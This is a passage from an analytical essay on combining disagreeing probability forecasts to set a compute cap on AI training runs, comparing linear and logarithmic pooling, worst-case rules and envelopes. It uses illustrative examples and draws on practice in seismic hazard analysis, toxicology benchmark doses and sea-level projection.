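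Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two sources, averaging the probabilities, taking the geometric mean of the odds and multiplying the odds all put an event above 50% in the same cases. Tests that only count correct yes-or-no calls at 50% therefore can't distinguish these rules. The Brier score instead weights mistakes at every threshold equally, while the logarithmic score weights mistakes at a 1% threshold about 25 times as heavily as those at 50%.

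When the harm is enormous, minimizing expected loss can make the cap awkwardly low. If b/H is 0.01%, the illustrative linear pool's best cap is about 10^19.3 FLOP, roughly five hours' work for one H100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the general objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed harm could justify prohibiting almost anything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is fair for a cap at 10^25 FLOP in the illustrative example, but it doesn't justify one at 10^19.3, which depends on the shape of a normal curve more than three standard deviations below the expert's median, in a region the expert probably never considered. In practice, the cap would reach the lowest enforceable level before it fell that far.

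### Averaging losses over rival models

Suppose again that each source is a rival model with probability wᵢ of being right. If model i is right, the expected loss from a cap c is the loss L(c, t) at each possible onset t, averaged over that model's density. Averaging over the models as well gives

Σ wᵢ ∫ L(c, t) fᵢ(t) dt = ∫ L(c, t) [Σ wᵢ fᵢ(t)] dt.

The expression in square brackets is the linear pool, so a government that averages expected losses over rival models is using the linear pool even if it never draws the curve. This holds for every loss function because the step only changes the order of two sums.

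Elkin and Pettigrew give a related theorem by Philippe Mongin. If everyone shares the same values and every source gives option A a higher expected value than option B, a linear pool will too. Any other rule that returns a single distribution will, in some cases, give B the higher expected value.

An invented example shows how this could happen with a cap. Two sources each give a 10% chance that the onset is at or below 10^25 FLOP. One puts 9.9% at or below 10^23 and 0.1% between 10^23 and 10^25, and the other reverses these two figures. A government that tolerates a 5% risk would reject a cap at 10^25 based on either source alone. Logarithmic pooling over these two ranges and everything above 10^25 gives a risk of only 2.2%, so the government would accept the cap.

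Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss a similar example of Cooke's, in which two experts agree that an old flashlight probably won't work but blame different faults. They suggest one might reply that if the experts disagree so strongly about the cause, their agreement about the result may be a coincidence and deserve little weight. That would be a reason to trust both sources less and rely on what the regulator believed without them, but hardly a reason to believe that the risk is a fifth of what each reported.

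The theorem depends on shared values. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two friends both want to see a film, one because she thinks it is probably a nature documentary and the other because he thinks it is probably a heist story. Each would hate the other kind. Pooling their probabilities equally gives the film an even chance of being either, so by either friend's tastes they should stay at home. Two governments could support the same treaty for similarly incompatible reasons, and no method of pooling their forecasts into one distribution would reliably preserve their agreement.

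### The case for the logarithmic pool

Defenders of the logarithmic pool can accept this algebra but reject the assumption behind it, that one of the sources is the right model. If the sources instead reflect different information about the same situation, there is no particular reason to think that averaging their expected losses is correct.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also argues for responding to very low probabilities. The argument is strongest when the other source knows little. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, and the logarithmic pool is about 3%. If the second expert says 50% only because they have no idea, and the first has strong evidence for 0.1%, then 3% is still too high but much closer to the truth than the plain average of 25%.

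The logarithmic pool also has a property that Elkin and Pettigrew call Evidence Pooling, which extends external Bayesianity to private evidence. Pooling people's opinions after each has updated on different evidence gives the same result as pooling their starting opinions and then updating on all the evidence together. But this requires the regulator to collect each person's probability for every fully specified possibility, including what the others might have seen. Elkin and Pettigrew remark that it would be easier to ask people for their evidence.

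They also describe a difficulty for the linear pool. Suppose an official with no opinion would adopt either expert's probability after hearing only that expert, and the average after hearing both. No consistent set of beliefs allows this if the experts might disagree. This is a reason not to treat the linear pool as a summary of what experts know, but it matters less for a regulator who thinks that one of three models is right, because that regulator wouldn't fully adopt any one model's figure. Many other pooling rules have the same inconsistency.

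For ordinary questions, the choice between averaging and geometric pooling often makes little difference. In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, exactly one of two readings of a question applied, so the plain average was correct. Geometric pooling still achieved 97% of the best possible gain in the logarithmic score over always answering 50%. When the two sources instead had independent evidence, the average achieved 79% and geometric pooling 83%.

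The illustrative trend extrapolation's confidence doesn't come from extra information, so the case for using the logarithmic pool here is weak. A regulator who prefers that pool on principle should at least adjust each source's estimate for the chance that the source is wrong before pooling. With the 5% allowance used here, that would raise the pooled probability at 10^25 FLOP from 0.75% to 6.4%.

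### Keeping the sources separate

A regulator can also choose not to pool the experts' distributions. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed the sixteen climate scientists and, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter report, warned that combining the scientists' distributions might not be appropriate because the range of opinion is informative. On this view, an analyst should analyze the decision under each expert's distribution separately and look for a choice that does reasonably well under all of them. Hammitt and Shlyakhter reply that somebody must eventually make a single decision.

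Elkin and Pettigrew describe two ways to make a decision from a set of distributions. The permissive way, maximality, rules out an option only if a single alternative ranks above it under every distribution. For the illustrative sources with b/H = 1%, maximality allows every cap from 10^21.6 FLOP, the best choice under the expert's distribution, to 10^25.8 FLOP, the best under the trend extrapolation. This range shows how much the sources disagree, but a legislature would still have to choose one number from about four orders of magnitude.

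The cautious method judges each option by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set, and picks the option whose worst result is best. In the illustrative example, it selects a cap of 10^21.6 FLOP. If the government instead requires a risk of at most 1% under every source, the cap is the lowest of the three 1st percentiles, 10^21.8 FLOP. Either cap would be the same if the expert's distribution were the only source.

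A worst-case test can conflict with every reasonable-looking average of a group's probabilities. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) shows that an option can fail the test even though it is best under a weighted average of those probabilities, while another option passes that is best under a distribution no weighted average could produce.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend a similar caution with a story about a used car. Stan would pay the full $9,999, Lisa would pay no more than $6,000, and they compromise on $8,000. A friend who appraises cars for a living then tells them it is worth at most $6,000. If they had bought only at a price both thought fair, they would have lost nothing. The story works because buyers lose little by walking away from a car. A very low compute cap means giving up medical and scientific work that people may badly want, so refusing every run that is risky by any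 source's estimate has a serious downside as a default.

The greatest weakness of the worst-case rule is that a single implausible source can set the cap. Suppose somebody adds a fourth illustrative source with a median of 10^20 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, roughly the view of the reader who commented on MIRI's essay. With a 1% tolerance under every source, the cap falls to 10^17.7 FLOP, which one A100 could perform in about 25 minutes. In the linear pool, giving that source a weight of 0.1% would lower the 1% cap only from 10^22.7 to 10^22.6 FLOP.

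The usual remedy is to admit only credible sources and act on the lowest of those. The cap can then depend on whether a single source falls just above or just below the regulator's threshold for credibility. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a softer rule, from a family of pools studied by Cooke, which takes the highest density that any source gives at each level and rescales the result. For the three original illustrative sources, it gives a 10% chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP, between the linear pool's 7.9% and the expert's 22.7%. But it too ignores differences in credibility among the admitted sources. If the regulator considers one source less credible than another, giving it a small weight in a linear pool expresses that judgment better than admitting it on equal terms.

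## How other fields set protective limits from disagreeing models

Nuclear engineers, food-safety regulators and coastal planners set limits using models that disagree. They take each limit from the tail of a distribution, and people in each field argue about whether and how to combine the models.

### Earthquake hazard: the mean or a percentile

A seismic hazard curve shows the annual chance that shaking at a site will exceed each possible level. Engineers choose a tolerable annual probability and use the curve to find the level of shaking they must design for. *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* (Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor, 2019) gives the US target for safety-related nuclear equipment as a mean annual chance of unacceptable performance of one in 100,000. The proposals for compute caps have no comparable target.

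Earthquake specialists usually use a logic tree to handle their disagreements about where faults lie, how strong earthquakes can get and how shaking fades with distance. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees* explains that each uncertain choice becomes a set of branches whose weights add up to one. A path through the tree takes one branch at every choice and produces one hazard curve. The OpenQuake software calculates every path if the tree is small and samples paths at random if it is large.

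The result is a set of weighted curves. At each level of shaking, an analyst can average the curves' annual probabilities, which gives the linear pool, or sort them and read off a percentile. For example, branches with 84% of the tree's weight give probabilities at or below the 84th percentile curve. Percentile averaging is different because it averages levels of shaking instead of ranking probabilities.

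Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, describe two approaches to reporting seismic hazard that they call irreconcilable. They say that McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in 2005 that the mean hazard is the hazard, while Abrahamson and Bommer argued the same year for describing the hazard with percentiles.

Marzocchi and colleagues argue for percentiles using an example with coins. One boy has two coins that land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and another has three that land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time, which is the weighted mean. If they pick one coin at the start and keep tossing it, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Earthquakes resemble the second case because the same unknown model applies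 every year.

However, someone betting on a single toss should use 54% in both cases. Setting a compute cap is more like that bet, because a given capability emerges only once.

### How a few branches come to dominate the mean

On logarithmic scales, a hazard curve is roughly a straight line over the range that matters for design:

H(a) = K × a^(−k)

H is the annual probability of shaking stronger than a, K is a constant and k is the steepness. Branches that give similar probabilities for moderate shaking can give very different ones for severe shaking if their steepness differs.

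In an invented example, ten equally weighted branches all give a one-in-1,000 annual chance of shaking above 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity). Nine have a steepness of 3, and the tenth has a steepness of 1.5.

| Tolerated annual chance | Design level from the mean | Design level from the 84th percentile | Tenth branch's share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.23 g | 0.22 g | 28% |
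| 1 in 100,000 | 0.63 g | 0.46 g | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 g | 1.0 g | 92% |

At a probability of one in a million, a tenth of the weight supplies nearly all of the mean and more than doubles the design level. Similarly, the expert in the illustrative AI example supplies 96% of the linear pool's probability at 10^25 FLOP. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which compares the branches of a US hazard model, notes that a branch close to the mean hazard may be far from the 50th percentile when outliers dominate.

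A limit based on the 84th percentile can be stricter than one based on the mean. Hashemi and colleagues find that for a typical site in the central and eastern United States, the 84th percentile of the annual chance of failure is 2.7 to 4.5 times the median. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a log scale), the mean is only 1.6 to 3.1 times the median. For such a curve, the mean exceeds the 84th percentile only when the 84th percentile is more than about 7.4 times the median.

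Hashemi and colleagues would base nuclear design on the 84th percentile because using the mean gives owners little reason to investigate a site thoroughly. They say cruder methods sometimes even lower the design requirement. They would calibrate their rule to make requirements stricter for poorly studied sites and leave them unchanged for well-studied ones. A compute cap needs this incentive less because it lies so far below the middle of the distribution that narrowing a source's curve usually allows a higher cap anyway.

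### Why the mean suits a compute cap better

With a 1% tolerance, the mean of the three illustrative sources gives a cap of 10^22.7 FLOP. The median of their probabilities gives 10^25.0 and the 84th percentile gives 10^21.8, so the choice of percentile alone can change the cap by a factor of more than a thousand.

The percentiles also depend on how the analyst describes the uncertainty. The National Academies compare a model in which earthquakes strike at random with one containing many uncertain faults. If little is known about the faults, the two models give about the same mean hazard but very different percentile curves. The curves differ because the analyst describes the uncertainty as chance in the first model and as lack of knowledge in the second.

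The same would happen with onset compute. Suppose an analyst split the illustrative sources into many scenarios, each with one exact onset value. In every scenario, the chance that a cap at 10^25 FLOP is too high would be either 0% or 100%. The mean chance would stay at 7.9%, but without any new evidence, the 84th percentile would fall from 22.7% to 0% and the 95th would rise from 22.7% to 100%.

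Marzocchi and colleagues can partly avoid this problem because they define the true hazard as the frequency of strong shaking over many similar periods at one site. An onset that happens once has no such frequency. Percentiles across sources can therefore show a regulator how much the sources disagree, but the mean is the better basis for a cap.

The mean hazard is only as reliable as the logic tree used to calculate it. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, two major studies of the same region in the 1980s produced significantly different mean hazards, largely from expert judgment. Ake, of the NRC, warns that leaving out uncertainty in the inputs can bias the mean. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether the branches are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Musson (2012), in *On the nature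 of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that a related objection matters only if a branch's weight is taken to be the probability that its model is true. Bayesian model averaging has the same problem with onset compute, where probably no source is exactly right.

### Toxicology: the benchmark dose

Toxicologists traditionally based limits on the highest dose in an animal study that caused no significant harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, explains that small or insensitive studies miss more effects, so they tend to produce higher "safe" doses. For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated effect at such a dose averages close to 10%. A cap based on the largest models not yet known to be dangerous has the same fault, since weaker tests appear to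 justify a higher cap.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) prefers the benchmark dose, which is the dose that causes a chosen small change, such as a 10% extra risk. The analyst fits curves to the data, works out a probability distribution for the benchmark dose and normally takes its 5th percentile as the starting point for a limit. Regulators then divide that dose by uncertainty factors that account for issues such as differences between animals and people. Poor data widen the distribution, which lowers its 5th percentile and makes the limit stricter.

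Several dose-response curves often fit the same data about equally well but disagree at low doses. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has recommended averaging them since 2017, and in 2022 it switched to Bayesian model averaging. For yes-or-no outcomes there are eight standard curves, each with a starting weight of one eighth by default.

More and colleagues apply this to a two-year study of a change in rats' thyroid cells.

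| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Rats with the change, out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 34 |
| 30 | 42 |

The benchmark was a 10% extra risk, meaning that a tenth of the rats that would otherwise have been unaffected develop the change. This raises the share of affected rats from about 12% to about 21%. The 5th percentile of the benchmark dose ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 mg per kg a day across the eight curves. The average over all the curves gave a best estimate of 4.2 and a 5th percentile of 2.1. Dividing 2.1 by a total uncertainty factor of 100, a common default, would give a limit for people of about 0.02 mg per kg a day.

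This is the closest formal parallel to a compute cap, because the limit comes from the lower tail of a linear pool of rival models. But the thyroid study had 88 affected rats to fit the curves to, and those data raised the best curve's weight from 12.5% to 40%. In the illustrative AI example, harmless runs up to 10^25 FLOP changed no source's weight by more than about five percentage points. The eight toxicology curves also disagree much less than the three illustrative AI sources. Their 5th percentiles differ by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of several thousand for the AI sources.

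EFSA would not normally derive a limit from a study that shows no sign of an effect at any dose. An AI regulator has the same kind of evidence for any capability that no model has yet shown.

### What to do when the interval is very wide

More and colleagues recommend considering an alternative to the lower bound if the best estimate is more than 20 times as high, or if the upper bound is more than 50 times as high. They acknowledge that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis and that nobody has tested them systematically. Their first alternative is the most likely benchmark dose, mainly when it is below the traditional no-effect dose. Otherwise the assessor can use the no-effect dose.

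This advice would make the cap less cautious if applied to the illustrative linear pool. The pool's median is more than 6,000 times its 5th percentile, far above the cut-off of 20. Its most likely value is near 10^28 FLOP, so the regulator would fall back on the largest run that tests had cleared. If that were 10^25 FLOP, the cap would be about four times higher than the pool's 5th percentile. The regulator would be ignoring the low end of the pool when the sources disagree most. Toxicologists can justify this approach more easily because they can run a better study, and because their tested doses limit how wrong the answer can be.

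A more informative prior (starting distribution) would narrow the interval, but More and colleagues show that one centred in the wrong place can bias the result. They advise analysts to decide whether to use such a prior before seeing how it affects the result, and not to change the settings afterwards to get a narrower interval. People who set weights for a compute cap should follow the same advice.

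*A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) supports the Bayesian approach with a small, poorly designed study. The older method, which resamples the data many times, gave intervals that depended heavily on the number of resamples, while the Bayesian intervals stayed stable. Stable intervals aren't necessarily accurate, though, and with so little data, some of the stability probably comes from the prior. In another case, a prior built from several past studies improved the estimate.

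### Sea level: one pooled curve or an envelope

The dangerous tail for sea-level rise is the upper one. Physical models of ice sheets are still too limited to establish how fast they could lose ice, so Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues pooled expert judgments in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). After they added the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above 2 metres under high emissions. For 2200, with 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. They advise planners to include scenarios above 2 metres this century. Co-author Willy Aspinall told the University of Bristol that looking only at the "likely" range, as an earlier international assessment had done, could mislead people about the true risks.

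The total also depends on whether the ice sheets would tend to melt quickly at the same time. Suppose three ice sheets are each expected to add 0.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a normal distribution. The 95th percentile of their total is 1.17 metres if they vary independently, but 1.41 metres if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In the actual study, allowing for such correlations raised the estimates by roughly 15%. A similar problem arises when a forecast date is converted into compute. If training runs tend to grow faster than expected in the same years that algorithms improve faster than expected, treating the two errors as independent makes the converted curve too narrow.

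Another co-author, Robert Kopp, and his colleagues have also used an envelope of distributions where the science is too unsettled for a single curve. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did the same in its 2021 report. For each amount of sea-level rise, the envelope runs from the lowest to the highest cumulative probability among the distributions.

For the three illustrative AI sources, the envelope would look like this:

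| Quantity | Lower edge | Upper edge | Linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP | 0.009% | 22.7% | 7.9% |
| 5th percentile (log10 FLOP) | 23.2 | 27.1 | 24.4 |
| Median (log10 FLOP) | 26.5 | 32 | 28.2 |

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* gives two reasons to be wary of a single curve. First, projections have diverged in recent decades as scientists learned more about the ice, so agreement at one moment may not last. Second, it cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that what experts know is compatible with too many probability distributions.

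*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* illustrates the second problem. It fitted uniform, beta and normal curves to expert assessments of Antarctic ice and found that the choice of curve made a considerable difference, particularly in the tails.

The illustrative expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 10^23.2, 10^26.5 and 10^29.8 FLOP. A normal curve fitted to these puts the 1st percentile at 10^21.8. Spreading the bottom 5% evenly over the two-thirds of an order of magnitude just below 10^23.2 puts it at 10^22.7, and a curve with thicker, exponential tails puts it at 10^20.9. All three match the expert's stated percentiles, yet their 1st percentiles differ by a factor of about 60. A regulator with a 1% tolerance should therefore ask experts for the 1st percentile directly.

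An envelope shows this kind of uncertainty, but a planner still has to choose a single height for a wall. One implausible source can also shift the envelope a long way, as it can with the worst-case rule. A regulator could publish the envelope alongside the linear pool and use the pool to set the cap.

### Limits on a quantity that moves

These fields also have evidence that is missing for onset compute. Earthquakes recur, so seismologists can compare hazard curves with what happens at a site, at least for moderate shaking. Toxicologists can repeat an experiment with more animals or lower doses. The amount of ice and the expansion of the oceans limit how far sea level can rise, and scientists can check projections against past climates. In the Antarctic study, adding past climate data and modern measurements changed one 90% range for the ice sheet's contribution to sea level by 2100 only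 from 0.14–0.55 to 0.15–0.55 metres, which suggests the experts' views were consistent with that evidence.

The dose of a chemical that harms a rat's thyroid also stays about the same from year to year, so evidence can accumulate, and EFSA's method allows the result of one study to become the starting point for the next. Onset compute, however, falls whenever algorithms improve. Suppose a regulator set a cap at the illustrative linear pool's 5th percentile, 10^24.4 FLOP. Three years later, with no other new evidence, that percentile would be about 10^23 FLOP if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or about 10^22 if they became six times as efficient.

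Toxicology's uncertainty factors suggest a way to account for algorithmic progress. The regulator could take a percentile that is correct for today's algorithms and divide it by the progress expected before the next revision. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, the factor would be 6 for a cap revised every year and 216 for one revised every three years, so more frequent revisions would allow a much higher initial cap.
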